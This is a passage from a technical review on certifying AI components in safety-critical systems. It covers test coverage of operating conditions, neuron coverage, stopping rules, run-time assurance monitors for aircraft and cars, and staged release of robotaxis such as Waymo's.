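*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) applies these steps to an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system has five parameters: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous instruction. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives about 55 million combinations.

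The team kept the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000 combinations. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 533 feet in ten seconds, so it can come within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude in that time only if their altitudes now differ by 633 feet or less. The team removed combinations beyond this limit and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, leaving 76,416.

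The existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 per cent. Nobody had collected the data with coverage in mind, and most rows repeated similar situations. The analysis also listed the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

The physical limit is a sound reason to leave combinations out, but the other reductions are more questionable. Two aircraft moving apart are safe only until the network gives an instruction, because a faulty network could tell the pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft. The largest reduction, from 55 million combinations to 192,000, came from fixing two parameters, so even full coverage of the remaining combinations would not test the network against an aircraft that climbs or descends.

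Listing the operating conditions can be harder than counting them. Car makers usually start from driving scenarios, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data the model will receive. With either approach, engineers have to describe how the parameters affect each other. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes some of these relationships, especially those that depend on the weather, as almost impossible to define in advance.

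One proposed method derives the operating domain from recorded data. It draws a small region around each recorded situation and treats a new situation as inside the domain if it is close enough to the recorded ones. This captures relationships that no expert wrote down. However, a condition that nobody recorded falls outside the domain, so the same data cannot show that the domain is complete.

### What testing every pair can detect

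Suppose the runway camera's domain has 20 parameters with five bins each. There are 5²⁰ full combinations, or about 95 trillion, which is far too many to test. EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance over all pairs of parameters. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bins, which makes 4,750 combinations in total.

| Parameters combined | Number of combinations |
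|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 142,500 |
| 4 | About 3 million |
| All 20 | About 95 trillion |

Every test sets all 20 parameters, so it covers 190 pairs of values. Covering all 4,750 pairs takes at least 25 tests, and specialised software can usually do it with about 50. Software engineers call this pairwise testing, and *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* applies it to test data for automated driving.

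Good evidence supports the method in conventional software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined faults in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two parameters were enough to trigger 70 to 97 per cent of the faults, depending on the software, and no fault needed more than six. A neural network has no written conditions that combine a few parameters at a time, so its errors may follow a different pattern.

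Pairwise testing would probably reveal that the camera always fails to detect obstacles in heavy rain at night, but it could easily miss a failure that also requires a particular kind of runway lighting. Fifty tests can include at most 57,000 of the 142,500 three-way combinations, so at least 60 per cent would go untested.

One test per pair is also weak evidence. If the camera misses one obstacle in ten in heavy rain at night, it has a 90 per cent chance of passing a single test. Testers would need 29 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. EASA does not specify how many tests each pair needs or how wide the bins should be, so an applicant could meet a weak version of the objective with very few images.

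A stricter applicant might want to show, with 95 per cent confidence for each combination of values, that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. Each of the 25 combinations for a pair of parameters would then need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, for a total of at least 75,000. This is feasible in a good simulator but expensive with real landings.

Engineers can use the same counts when a component moves to a new environment. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a research poster, suggests comparing the combinations in the training data with those in data from the new environment. For the runway camera, this comparison would list the combinations of conditions at a new airport that are missing from the training data.

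### Conditions, frequencies and neurons

Engineers sometimes use "coverage" for quite different measurements, and a good score on one may hide a poor score on another.

| Measure | What engineers compare | How a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of conditions | The combinations tested and those in the operating domain | One easy image may count as covering a combination |
| Representativeness | How often conditions occur in the test data and in service | Rare conditions may have hardly any tests |
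| Neuron coverage | The neurons that tests activate and all the neurons in the network | An active neuron may contribute to a wrong answer |

For simple parameters, such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests to check whether values appear in the data as often as they should. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. Another option is a program that estimates whether a whole data set came from the operating domain. Engineers would check that program on data sets from inside and outside the domain.

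The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of EASA's research project on these problems, identifies more than 15 factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the tools the consortium tested could isolate any of these factors. A poor score may therefore show that something is wrong with the data, but not whether engineers should collect data under new conditions or correct the proportions of existing ones.

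### Does neuron coverage predict the discovery of faults?

A neuron is a unit in a network that combines several numbers into one output. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with a measure that counts a neuron as covered if at least one test raises its output above a chosen threshold. In their experiments, ten random inputs executed all of a network's code but activated at most about a third of its neurons.

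Their program searched for inputs that increased neuron coverage and on which several similar networks disagreed. It found thousands of errors, including wrong steering decisions. Searching for disagreement is an effective way to find errors by itself, so the result could not show how much neuron coverage had helped.

Later experiments examined this more directly:

- Zenan Li and colleagues (2019) compared sets of natural images that contained different numbers of misclassified ones. They found no strong correlation between the number of errors in a set and its coverage.
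- Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) modified programs that generate misleading images so that they also rewarded neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and a narrower range of predictions.
- Yizhen Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks using 25 measures of coverage, robustness and resistance to attack. They found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness.
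- Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) used five networks and four data sets. They grouped similar misclassified images together so that many errors with one apparent cause counted as a single fault. The variety of visual features in a test set predicted the number of faults better than coverage inside the network did.

Neuron coverage is also used to decide which images people should label first. Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella tested this with 32,200 trained models in 2022 and found that simple measures of a network's uncertainty about its answer were better than neuron coverage at picking out the images it got wrong.

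Some researchers still expect a better internal measure to work. Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues (2023) accepted that existing neuron measures had little connection with the quality of a test set, but reported better results with a new measure of how the outputs of a whole layer vary together. Stefani and colleagues also see a use for internal coverage, because a network may represent two very different situations in nearly the same way. This research is reasonable, but little evidence would support a certification target such as 90 per cent neuron coverage.

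### When new tests stop revealing new problems

Testers often stop when new tests no longer reveal new kinds of failure, a point they call saturation. This is weaker evidence of complete testing than it may seem, because a kind of failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 tests has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the next 500.

The Good–Turing estimate measures how much may still be missing. Alan Turing devised the idea during his wartime codebreaking work, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. If testers have drawn n random samples and f₁ kinds of situation have appeared exactly once, then

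P(next sample is a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose testers classify 10,000 landings and find 12 kinds of situation that occurred only once. The chance that the next landing will be of a new kind is about 12/10,000, or 0.12 per cent. This is the chance that a landing picked at random from the 10,000 is of a different kind from all the others, since only 12 of them are.

The figure of 0.12 per cent is only an estimate. If another five kinds of situation appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent range of about 0.03 to 0.21 per cent. At 0.12 per cent, crews would meet a new kind about once in 830 landings.

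A new situation does not necessarily cause a failure, but a cautious assessor might assume that it does. Unseen situations alone would then put the failure rate above a limit of one in 1,000 landings, even if the component had passed every test so far.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the samples are not independent. For example, if testers count camera images instead of whole landings, almost every situation will appear dozens of times, so the estimate may be zero.

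The result also depends on how testers categorize situations. If they put every obstacle in one category, the estimate will soon reach zero, but if they treat every image as its own category, it will stay at 100 per cent. Testers should therefore fix the categories before they see the results. They also have to sample from real use, because they can't learn how often animals appear on runways from a simulator that never produces animals.

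Even when these conditions hold, an estimate of zero does not prove that nothing is missing. A kind of situation that occurs once in 10,000 landings has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000 landings. With n samples, the smallest estimate above zero is 1/n, so measuring a chance of one in a billion requires about a billion samples.

### A rule that combines several measures

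Tests designed to provoke dangerous events can reduce coverage. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated a car on a straight road with up to five pedestrians. When there were only a few pedestrians, those with more sophisticated behaviour stepped in front of the car more often, but their tests covered fewer situations because each test ended as soon as a pedestrian stepped out. A team that measures only dangerous events or only coverage would miss this trade-off.

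Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a stopping rule that uses both. They designed it for simulators in which a generative model produces traffic that reacts to the car. Testing of one family of scenarios may stop when, over a recent series of runs:

- coverage has grown by less than a set amount;
- the number of newly discovered kinds of failure is below a set limit;
- the confidence interval for the failure probability is narrower than a set width.

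Testers must also have covered every required condition and kept the number of faulty simulations low. A request for a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrians, so Cui and colleagues count a condition only if it occurred in a plausible run that did not duplicate an earlier one. In their main experiment, the simulator carried out 304 of 360 requests fully and the other 56 only partly.

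Suppose the required width is one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence. A car that never fails can meet this condition after about 300 runs, while one that fails in 10 per cent of runs needs about 14,000. The second car could still satisfy the whole rule, because the rule determines when further testing is no longer informative, not whether the car is safe enough. A regulator would have to add an acceptance criterion, such as an upper limit on the failure probability.

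Testers who repeatedly check the confidence interval for the failure rate need limits that account for the repeated checks. Even then, the interval applies only to the mixture of scenarios they simulated. If they simulated mostly dangerous situations, the failure rate on real roads could be very different.

### From coverage to a failure rate

The best argument for coverage is that it lets testers examine rare, dangerous combinations of operating conditions far sooner than random sampling does. If a combination occurs once in 100,000 landings, testers need about 300,000 random landings for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. With a coverage list, they can create it in a simulator on the first day.

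The main objection is that full coverage of operating conditions does not give a probability of failure. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction. They varied the car's speed, the time to collision and the grip of the road, and reported 100 per cent coverage of these parameters. Steering strategies avoided a collision in 81 per cent of cases. That rate may not hold on real roads, where some combinations of speed and grip are far more common than others.

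Importance weighting can correct for this. Testers deliberately run more tests in rare or dangerous conditions, then give each result a weight:

weight = share of the condition in real use / share of the condition in the tests

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all the failures, divided by the number of tests. Suppose testers run 10,000 simulated landings, half of them in heavy rain at night. These conditions account for 0.05 per cent of real landings, so each test in them has a weight of 0.0005/0.5, or 0.001. If the camera fails 100 of these tests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate in service is

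100 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.00001

This is one failure in 100,000 landings. A random sample of 10,000 landings would have had a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures. The weighted test finds the weakness and estimates how often it would cause a failure.

The method doesn't remove the need to test ordinary conditions. After 5,000 ordinary landings without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate in those conditions is below about one in 1,700. That limit is 60 times the estimated total failure rate. Using half the tests for rare conditions makes this limit higher than it would be after 10,000 random landings. Importance weighting can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if engineers have good reason to believe most failures occur in the conditions they test more often.

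The weights also have to be right. If heavy rain at night is ten times as common as the engineers thought, the failure rate in those conditions contributes ten times as much to the overall rate as they estimated. A condition that occurs in service but never in the tests adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. The coverage list can reveal such omissions before anyone calculates the rate.

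Stefani and colleagues also mention subset simulation, which estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Engineers might first estimate how often two aircraft come within 1,000 feet, then how often those encounters come within 800 feet, and so on down to a collision. If each of six stages has a probability of one in ten, the probability of a collision is one in a million, but no stage needs millions of simulations. The method requires a good measure of how close each run came to failure, which is easier to define for aircraft separation than for a camera that misses an object.

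### When the component is a general-purpose model

All these methods depend on a list of operating conditions, which is hard to write for a general-purpose model. For example, an airline might want to use a large language model to read notices about runway closures and tell the crew which ones affect their landing.

The main difficulty with notices is sorting them by meaning, not their enormous number. A camera can also receive an enormous number of images, but engineers can describe many of the differences between them with physical quantities such as brightness and distance. They could sort notices by length, language and airport, but "closed until 0600" and "closed from 0600" would fall into the same bins despite having opposite meanings, so a test of one would count as covering the other.

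The model may also receive earlier messages, documents or unexpected instructions, any of which could change its answer. Its output is open-ended too, so it might identify the right runway but give the wrong time, or add a restriction that does not exist. Testers therefore have to define the possible kinds of failure as well as the possible inputs.

EASA's guidance on ready-made models would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. The applicant has to check that the model's original operating domain is compatible with the new one, analyse the model's functions, and deactivate those that the aircraft will not use. A general-purpose model may have no precise original domain. Its ability to translate or write stories may also depend on many of the same weights as its ability to read notices, so engineers may have no separate function to switch off.

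The applicant would also need an independent test set. This is hard to guarantee if the developer keeps the training data secret, but the applicant could use notices issued after training ended.

EASA's latest proposal includes large language models. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal, applicants could use ready-made models under strict limits on how critical the function is. EASA would still not consider artificial general intelligence possible to certify. Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee the failure rates that critical systems need, which he puts at around one failure per 100 million hours.

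The most practical approach is to restrict how the model is used instead of describing everything it can do. The airline could accept only notices in a standard format, pass them to the model one at a time, and require it to choose from a short list of answers. Engineers could then define bins for the type of closure, the times and the runway, and test combinations of those bins. With these restrictions, however, a small model trained only on notices, or even a hand-written program, might be easier to certify.

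## Can a safety monitor reduce the evidence needed from the trained component?

Engineers can limit both a component's inputs and the effects of its output. To limit the effects of its output, they add a safety monitor, a simpler and separately verified part that checks the component in operation and switches to a safe fallback when necessary. If the monitor and the fallback always work, the aircraft stays safe whatever the component does, and the applicant may need far less evidence about the component.

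### The Simplex arrangement

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from 1998. A complex component, such as a neural network, controls the vehicle most of the time because it performs better, although nobody has verified it. A simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. In every control cycle, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The complex component proposes a command.
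2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state if it follows that command until the next cycle.
3. If the fallback could still keep the vehicle safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the fallback.

The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while there is still time to recover. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

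Suppose an automated car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and its fallback brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5), or 40 metres. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can cover another 8 metres before braking starts, so the monitor must switch to the fallback at least 48 metres from the wall. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, stopping alone takes 200 metres, so a switching distance calculated for dry roads would be far too short.

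The complex component that a monitor oversees can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on monitors for automated vehicles, describes the same arrangement in an airliner, the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

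Engineers normally prove in advance that the fallback controller works from every state inside the boundary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. Even a neural network can then serve as the fallback, but the checks must still be correct.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

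Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for it, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft.

The standard adds an input manager to the Simplex parts. The input manager checks incoming data before the monitor or the fallback uses them, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees. The standard also distinguishes the trigger threshold, where recovery starts, from the outer bounds, beyond which the whole arrangement has failed. The distance between them has to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

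Designers must also work out where the protection applies. They list the conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour and those in which some fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and the protection covers only the overlap. If a drone's monitor works at any height but its recovery manoeuvre needs 60 metres of height, ASTM does not allow designers to rely on the protection below 60 metres, so landings would need another safety argument.

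According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other contributors to the standard, the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a failure of that function would be catastrophic, all three must meet Level A. The approach therefore moves the most demanding work to parts that conventional methods can handle. The complex component must still be developed carefully, and ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance as a substitute for good design.

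How much credit an applicant can claim is less clear. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found relatively little guidance in the aviation literature on how architecture affects safety requirements or makes a system easier to assure.

### How much a monitor improves the failure rate

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 uses and its monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, one use in 100,000 has an unsafe outcome. Some failures may have a cause that also defeats the monitor. If f is the component's failure rate, c is the share of its failures that also defeat the monitor, and m is the share of the rest that the monitor misses, then

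unsafe rate = f × [c + (1 − c) × m]

| Component failures that also defeat the monitor | Unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | One in 100,000 |
| 1% | About one in 50,000 |
| 10% | About one in 9,200 |
| 50% | About one in 2,000 |

With a 10 per cent overlap, a monitor that caught every failure outside it would improve the rate only from one in 9,200 to one in 10,000. Engineers would gain much more by reducing the overlap.

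A trained component and its monitor often share causes of failure. Fog can hide an obstacle from both the camera network and a monitor that uses the same images. As with redundant programs, both parts may also contain the same design mistake. If both run on one computer, a crash can stop them together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switching logic run in every cycle. Sensor processing is another weak point. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a 2008 accident in which an Airbus A330's software, which had no independently designed backup, mishandled false spikes in airflow-angle data.

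The formula does not reduce the amount of testing if testers wait for component failures to occur naturally. To show directly that the whole system has an unsafe outcome no more than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 uses without one. To show instead that the monitor misses no more than 1 per cent of component failures, they need about 300 such failures, all of which it catches. A component that fails once in 1,000 uses takes about 300,000 uses to produce that many failures.

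Testers can save time by causing failures deliberately, for instance by replacing the camera network's output with a wrong one. This measures how often the monitor misses an arbitrary error, but not how often the conditions that cause real errors also make the monitor fail. To measure that, testers have to present difficult conditions, such as fog and low sun, to the component and the monitor together.

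A simple monitor is a better way to save effort. Littlewood and Rushby showed that, for two-channel systems, an assessor can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple channel contains any dangerous fault, without estimating how often both fail together. The simple channel must plausibly be free of dangerous faults, and the assessor must judge its whole design, not just its code. A monitor that compares a car's speed with its distance from a wall might qualify if its sensors are trustworthy, but a second neural network would not.

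### Storing every known error

For some components, engineers can find every error before the system enters service. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that tells pilots to turn and one that tells them to climb or descend. The full systems look up their advice in tables that need at least 4 gibibytes of memory even after heavy reduction, while a typical flight computer has a few hundred megabytes.

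The team trained small networks to reproduce the tables of the simplified systems. They then ran the networks on every entry and stored the correct advice for each one the networks got wrong. In operation, the combined program, called a safety net, checks these corrections first and uses a network only if the situation is not there.

| | Turn advice | Climb or descend advice |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
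| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The combined system is correct in every situation in the tables. A worse network would only need a longer list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective for a generalisation guarantee, since the generalisation gap is zero. They trained and tested on the same data because the networks only had to memorise a known table.

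The argument is sound for the situations in the tables, but real aircraft also encounter situations that fall between them. The program rounds each situation to the nearest one in the table, whereas the original systems interpolate, so the program's advice may differ from theirs. An earlier safety net used formal proofs to cover whole regions between the table entries, but only for aircraft at fixed speeds and at a single time before their closest approach. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. The turn system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, and each part of a full version would have about 1.2 billion situations instead of 53,792.

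A safety net also requires someone to know the right answer for every input in advance. Collision avoidance has a table of these answers, but no such table could exist for camera images.

### When there is no simple check of the answer

A monitor for the runway camera cannot easily check the answer "the runway is clear", because it would have to detect obstacles itself, which is the task engineers needed a neural network for. It can instead check the network's inputs, outputs or internal representations (the numbers the network calculates between input and output) for signs that the answer is unreliable.

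| What engineers monitor | Example of a check | Example of an error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Is the image too dark, or unlike the training images? | The network misses an obstacle in an ordinary image |
| Outputs | Do several networks agree? Could the object have moved that far since the last frame? | All the networks make the same plausible mistake |
| Internal representations | Did the network find the features it normally relies on? | It finds those features in the wrong object |

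Checks on inputs include out-of-domain detection, which aims to recognise conditions the component was not meant for. Fixed limits work well when the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the helicopter model's 14 flight parameters. For images, engineers often measure how far a new image is from the training images, using a mathematical description of their features. Even a perfect out-of-domain detector would miss many errors. If a network gets 2 per cent of its in-domain test images wrong, the detector should still accept that 2 per cent.

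Checks on outputs can catch some of these errors, especially if they rely on physics. The network's own confidence is weaker evidence. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026), a paper from a company that builds automation with independent checks, points out that a model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and that its confidence shares its blind spots. Several networks trained on the same images may also have the same blind spots.

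Internal checks are the newest of these. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image, from which a landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. The paper breaks the network's internal numbers down into 512 recurring patterns. The images come from two flight simulators and two collections of satellite pictures. The paper labels a pattern "content" if it appears about equally often in all four sources, as runway edges should, and "style" if it is concentrated in some of them, as a simulator's colours would be.

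About 82 per cent of the network's reliance was on content patterns, which suggests that it had mostly learned about runways. A second version, trained from scratch, had a larger average error, 7.4 pixels instead of 4.4, but its score of 80 per cent differed from the first by no more than chance could explain. The score therefore could not show which network was more accurate.

The team then built a monitor that checks whether enough of the expected patterns are present. It used only 34 of the 512 patterns and reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen image with a runway higher than a randomly chosen image without one 96 per cent of the time.

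That is a good result for a simple monitor, but it would not be enough to protect a landing. If the scores for good and bad images followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with this AUROC that rejected 1 per cent of good images would miss about 44 per cent of bad ones. The test was also artificial, because the team made the bad images by cropping out every runway corner. Errors of just over two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, and the study did not test whether the monitor detects such errors when the runway is in view. Valentin and colleagues add that if all four image sources share a trait, such as clear skies, their method could wrongly treat it as content.

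Proponents have two good replies to the problem of perception. First, the monitor can use a different kind of sensor. A radar can detect a truck in fog that hides it from a camera, so the two should fail together less often, though both may miss a small piece of debris. Second, the system can make the answer easier to check. *Certified Control* proposes that the complex component supply evidence for its answer, such as the laser measurements that show a clear road, and that a simple monitor check only this evidence. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, but the monitor still needs trustworthy measurements and a rule for when they are sufficient.

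### Dangerous fallbacks and false alarms

When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the obvious safe action is to climb. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, which keeps it away from towns. Many systems have no equivalent. An airliner, for example, cannot end its flight abruptly. Its crew can abandon a landing, but this uses fuel and may lead to another attempt in the same fog.

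The calculation should also include the risk of the fallback itself. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of uses and the fallback causes an accident once in every 1,000 times it is triggered. False alarms then cause one accident in 100,000 uses, as many as the missed failures cause in the independent case. Making the monitor more sensitive may therefore catch more failures but still increase the total risk.

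False alarms also outnumber true ones when failures are rare. A component that fails once in 1,000 uses will fail 100 times in 100,000, and the monitor will catch 99 of those failures. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. An operator who has seen ten false alarms for every true one has good reason to doubt the next, and may ignore it or turn the monitor off. ASTM recommends that designers specify an acceptable false-alarm rate, but its main text gives no figure.

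A monitor that acts by itself does not depend on an operator heeding a warning. It can wait until the last moment at which the fallback still works, as ground-collision systems do, so it rarely interferes with normal flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe newer methods that change a command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching to a separate controller. These approaches are convincing where engineers can calculate the last safe moment, as they can for a dive towards known terrain, but they help much less when the monitor cannot determine whether the camera has missed something.

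### Keeping the monitor when the component changes

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a slide presentation, makes the ambitious claim that the architecture prevents a trained component's unexpected behavior from affecting safety. Hobbs and colleagues similarly argue that engineers can change the complex component without repeating the safety verification, but still expect some confidence in the component itself. ASTM wrote the 2021 edition partly to make such upgrades easier after certification.

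A monitor like the one that stops the car before the wall can reduce the evidence needed from the trained component. The monitor's proof covers any command the component might issue, so it remains valid after retraining. The developers then need to test the component mainly to find out how often it triggers the fallback. Some engineers hope to use the same reasoning for components that learn in service.

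Retraining the component can invalidate a safety argument that relies on a monitor's measured miss rate. If retraining raises the component's failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, unsafe outcomes become ten times as common even if the monitor misses the same fraction of failures. Retraining may also change which conditions cause errors, so testers have to measure again how often the component and the monitor fail together. A monitor of internal representations depends even more closely on the component, because retraining can change the patterns the monitor is built to detect. Engineers may then have to rebuild the monitor before they can test it.

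## How are automated vehicles tested and released in stages?

Developers of automated vehicles retrain their models and change their software so often that few versions stay in use long enough for a test of hundreds of millions of miles. They release their systems in stages, and at each stage they try to expose the public to no more risk than the evidence so far justifies.

Engineers classify automated driving by level. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while a person supervises. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its operating domain. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are Level 4. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States and has published its release criteria and mileage.

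### From simulation to a public service

California issues separate permits for the later stages, so a company there follows a clear sequence.

| Stage | Who allows it | Main evidence | What would send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The developer | Results in recorded and invented scenarios | Collisions that a good driver would avoid |
| Closed track | The developer | Real sensors and brakes in staged conflicts | Failures, or results that differ from the simulation |
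| Road tests with a safety driver | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Earlier tests, trained drivers and insurance | A serious crash or frequent interventions |
| Driverless tests | DMV, under a second permit | The developer's certification that the car can drive itself in a stated domain | A serious crash or a suspended permit |
| Public service | DMV and, for passenger services, the Public Utilities Commission | Test record and passenger safety plan | A suspension, a recall or the developer's own decision |
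| Expansion | The developer, and the same agencies for major changes | Record in service | Worse results than the developer predicted |

In an early application to run cars without a test driver, Waymo cited five million miles on public roads and more than a billion simulated miles a year. Simulation lets engineers repeat situations that are too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a child running into the road. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company evaluated its system's ability to avoid crashes, complete trips without a driver and obey traffic rules. It tested the software in individual scenarios, then in large simulated deployments.

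Track tests can reveal hardware delays or reflections that the simulator left out. Road tests add real traffic, but when a safety driver intervenes, nobody sees what the car would have done next. Engineers can replay the situation in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed, though the estimate depends on how the simulated people react.

How far to drive at this stage is largely a matter of judgement. Betschinske and colleagues cite a draft standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much test driving for Level 3 systems as for current Level 2 systems. They point out that if the distance were calculated from the acceptable risk, as is done for Level 2, it would be impractical to drive.

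A safety driver is also an imperfect safeguard. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

The first driverless stage is usually small. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to company figures used in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of crash rates. In January 2024, Waymo sent California's utilities commission an updated passenger safety plan that cited its record over 7.1 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2024). The commission approved paid driverless rides in Los Angeles that March.

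### Four standards for four kinds of problem

Developers use several standards to look for hazards before and during these stages. A pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a dark road, as in Tempe, can illustrate which part of this search each of four standards covers.

| Standard | Subject | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A broken chip freezes the camera image |
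| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system without faults | The camera works as designed, but glare hides the pedestrian |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components and their data | The training images include too few people pushing bicycles |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The developer assumes that people cross only at crossings |

The standards overlap, so missing training images could also fall under ISO 21448. Under that standard, developers repeat a cycle in which they identify hazards, set acceptance criteria, change the design if the risk is too high, test known scenarios and then search for unknown ones. UL 4600 describes what a safety case should cover but doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving.

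In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that these standards concentrate on the vehicle's own functions and neglect its effect on traffic. For example, a car may detect everything correctly and still brake so hard that the car behind hits it.

### Waymo's release criteria

Waymo reviews each new version of its system against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe.

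| Area | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Engineering | System hazards; cybersecurity; verification of requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rates; blocking traffic; traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injuries |
| Remaining problems | Worst plausible effects of known bugs; management of open risks; monitoring in service |

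To test collision avoidance, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users cause and compare the car with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Each group of scenarios has a minimum total score, so good results in some scenarios can offset bad ones in others.

Waymo predicts collision rates by combining real collisions and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out. It compares the predicted rate at each level of severity with the rates for human drivers and for earlier versions of its software. Some of the data come from those earlier versions, so the prediction depends partly on how similar the new version is to them.

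For severe injuries, one sign Waymo looks at is how often it still discovers new kinds of dangerous situations. This has the same weakness as any test for saturation, because a rare kind of situation can go undiscovered for a long time.

Three groups share the decision to release a version. The specialists responsible for each method propose targets and report the results. A committee of senior leaders recommends whether to release, and a safety board makes the final decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a bad result.

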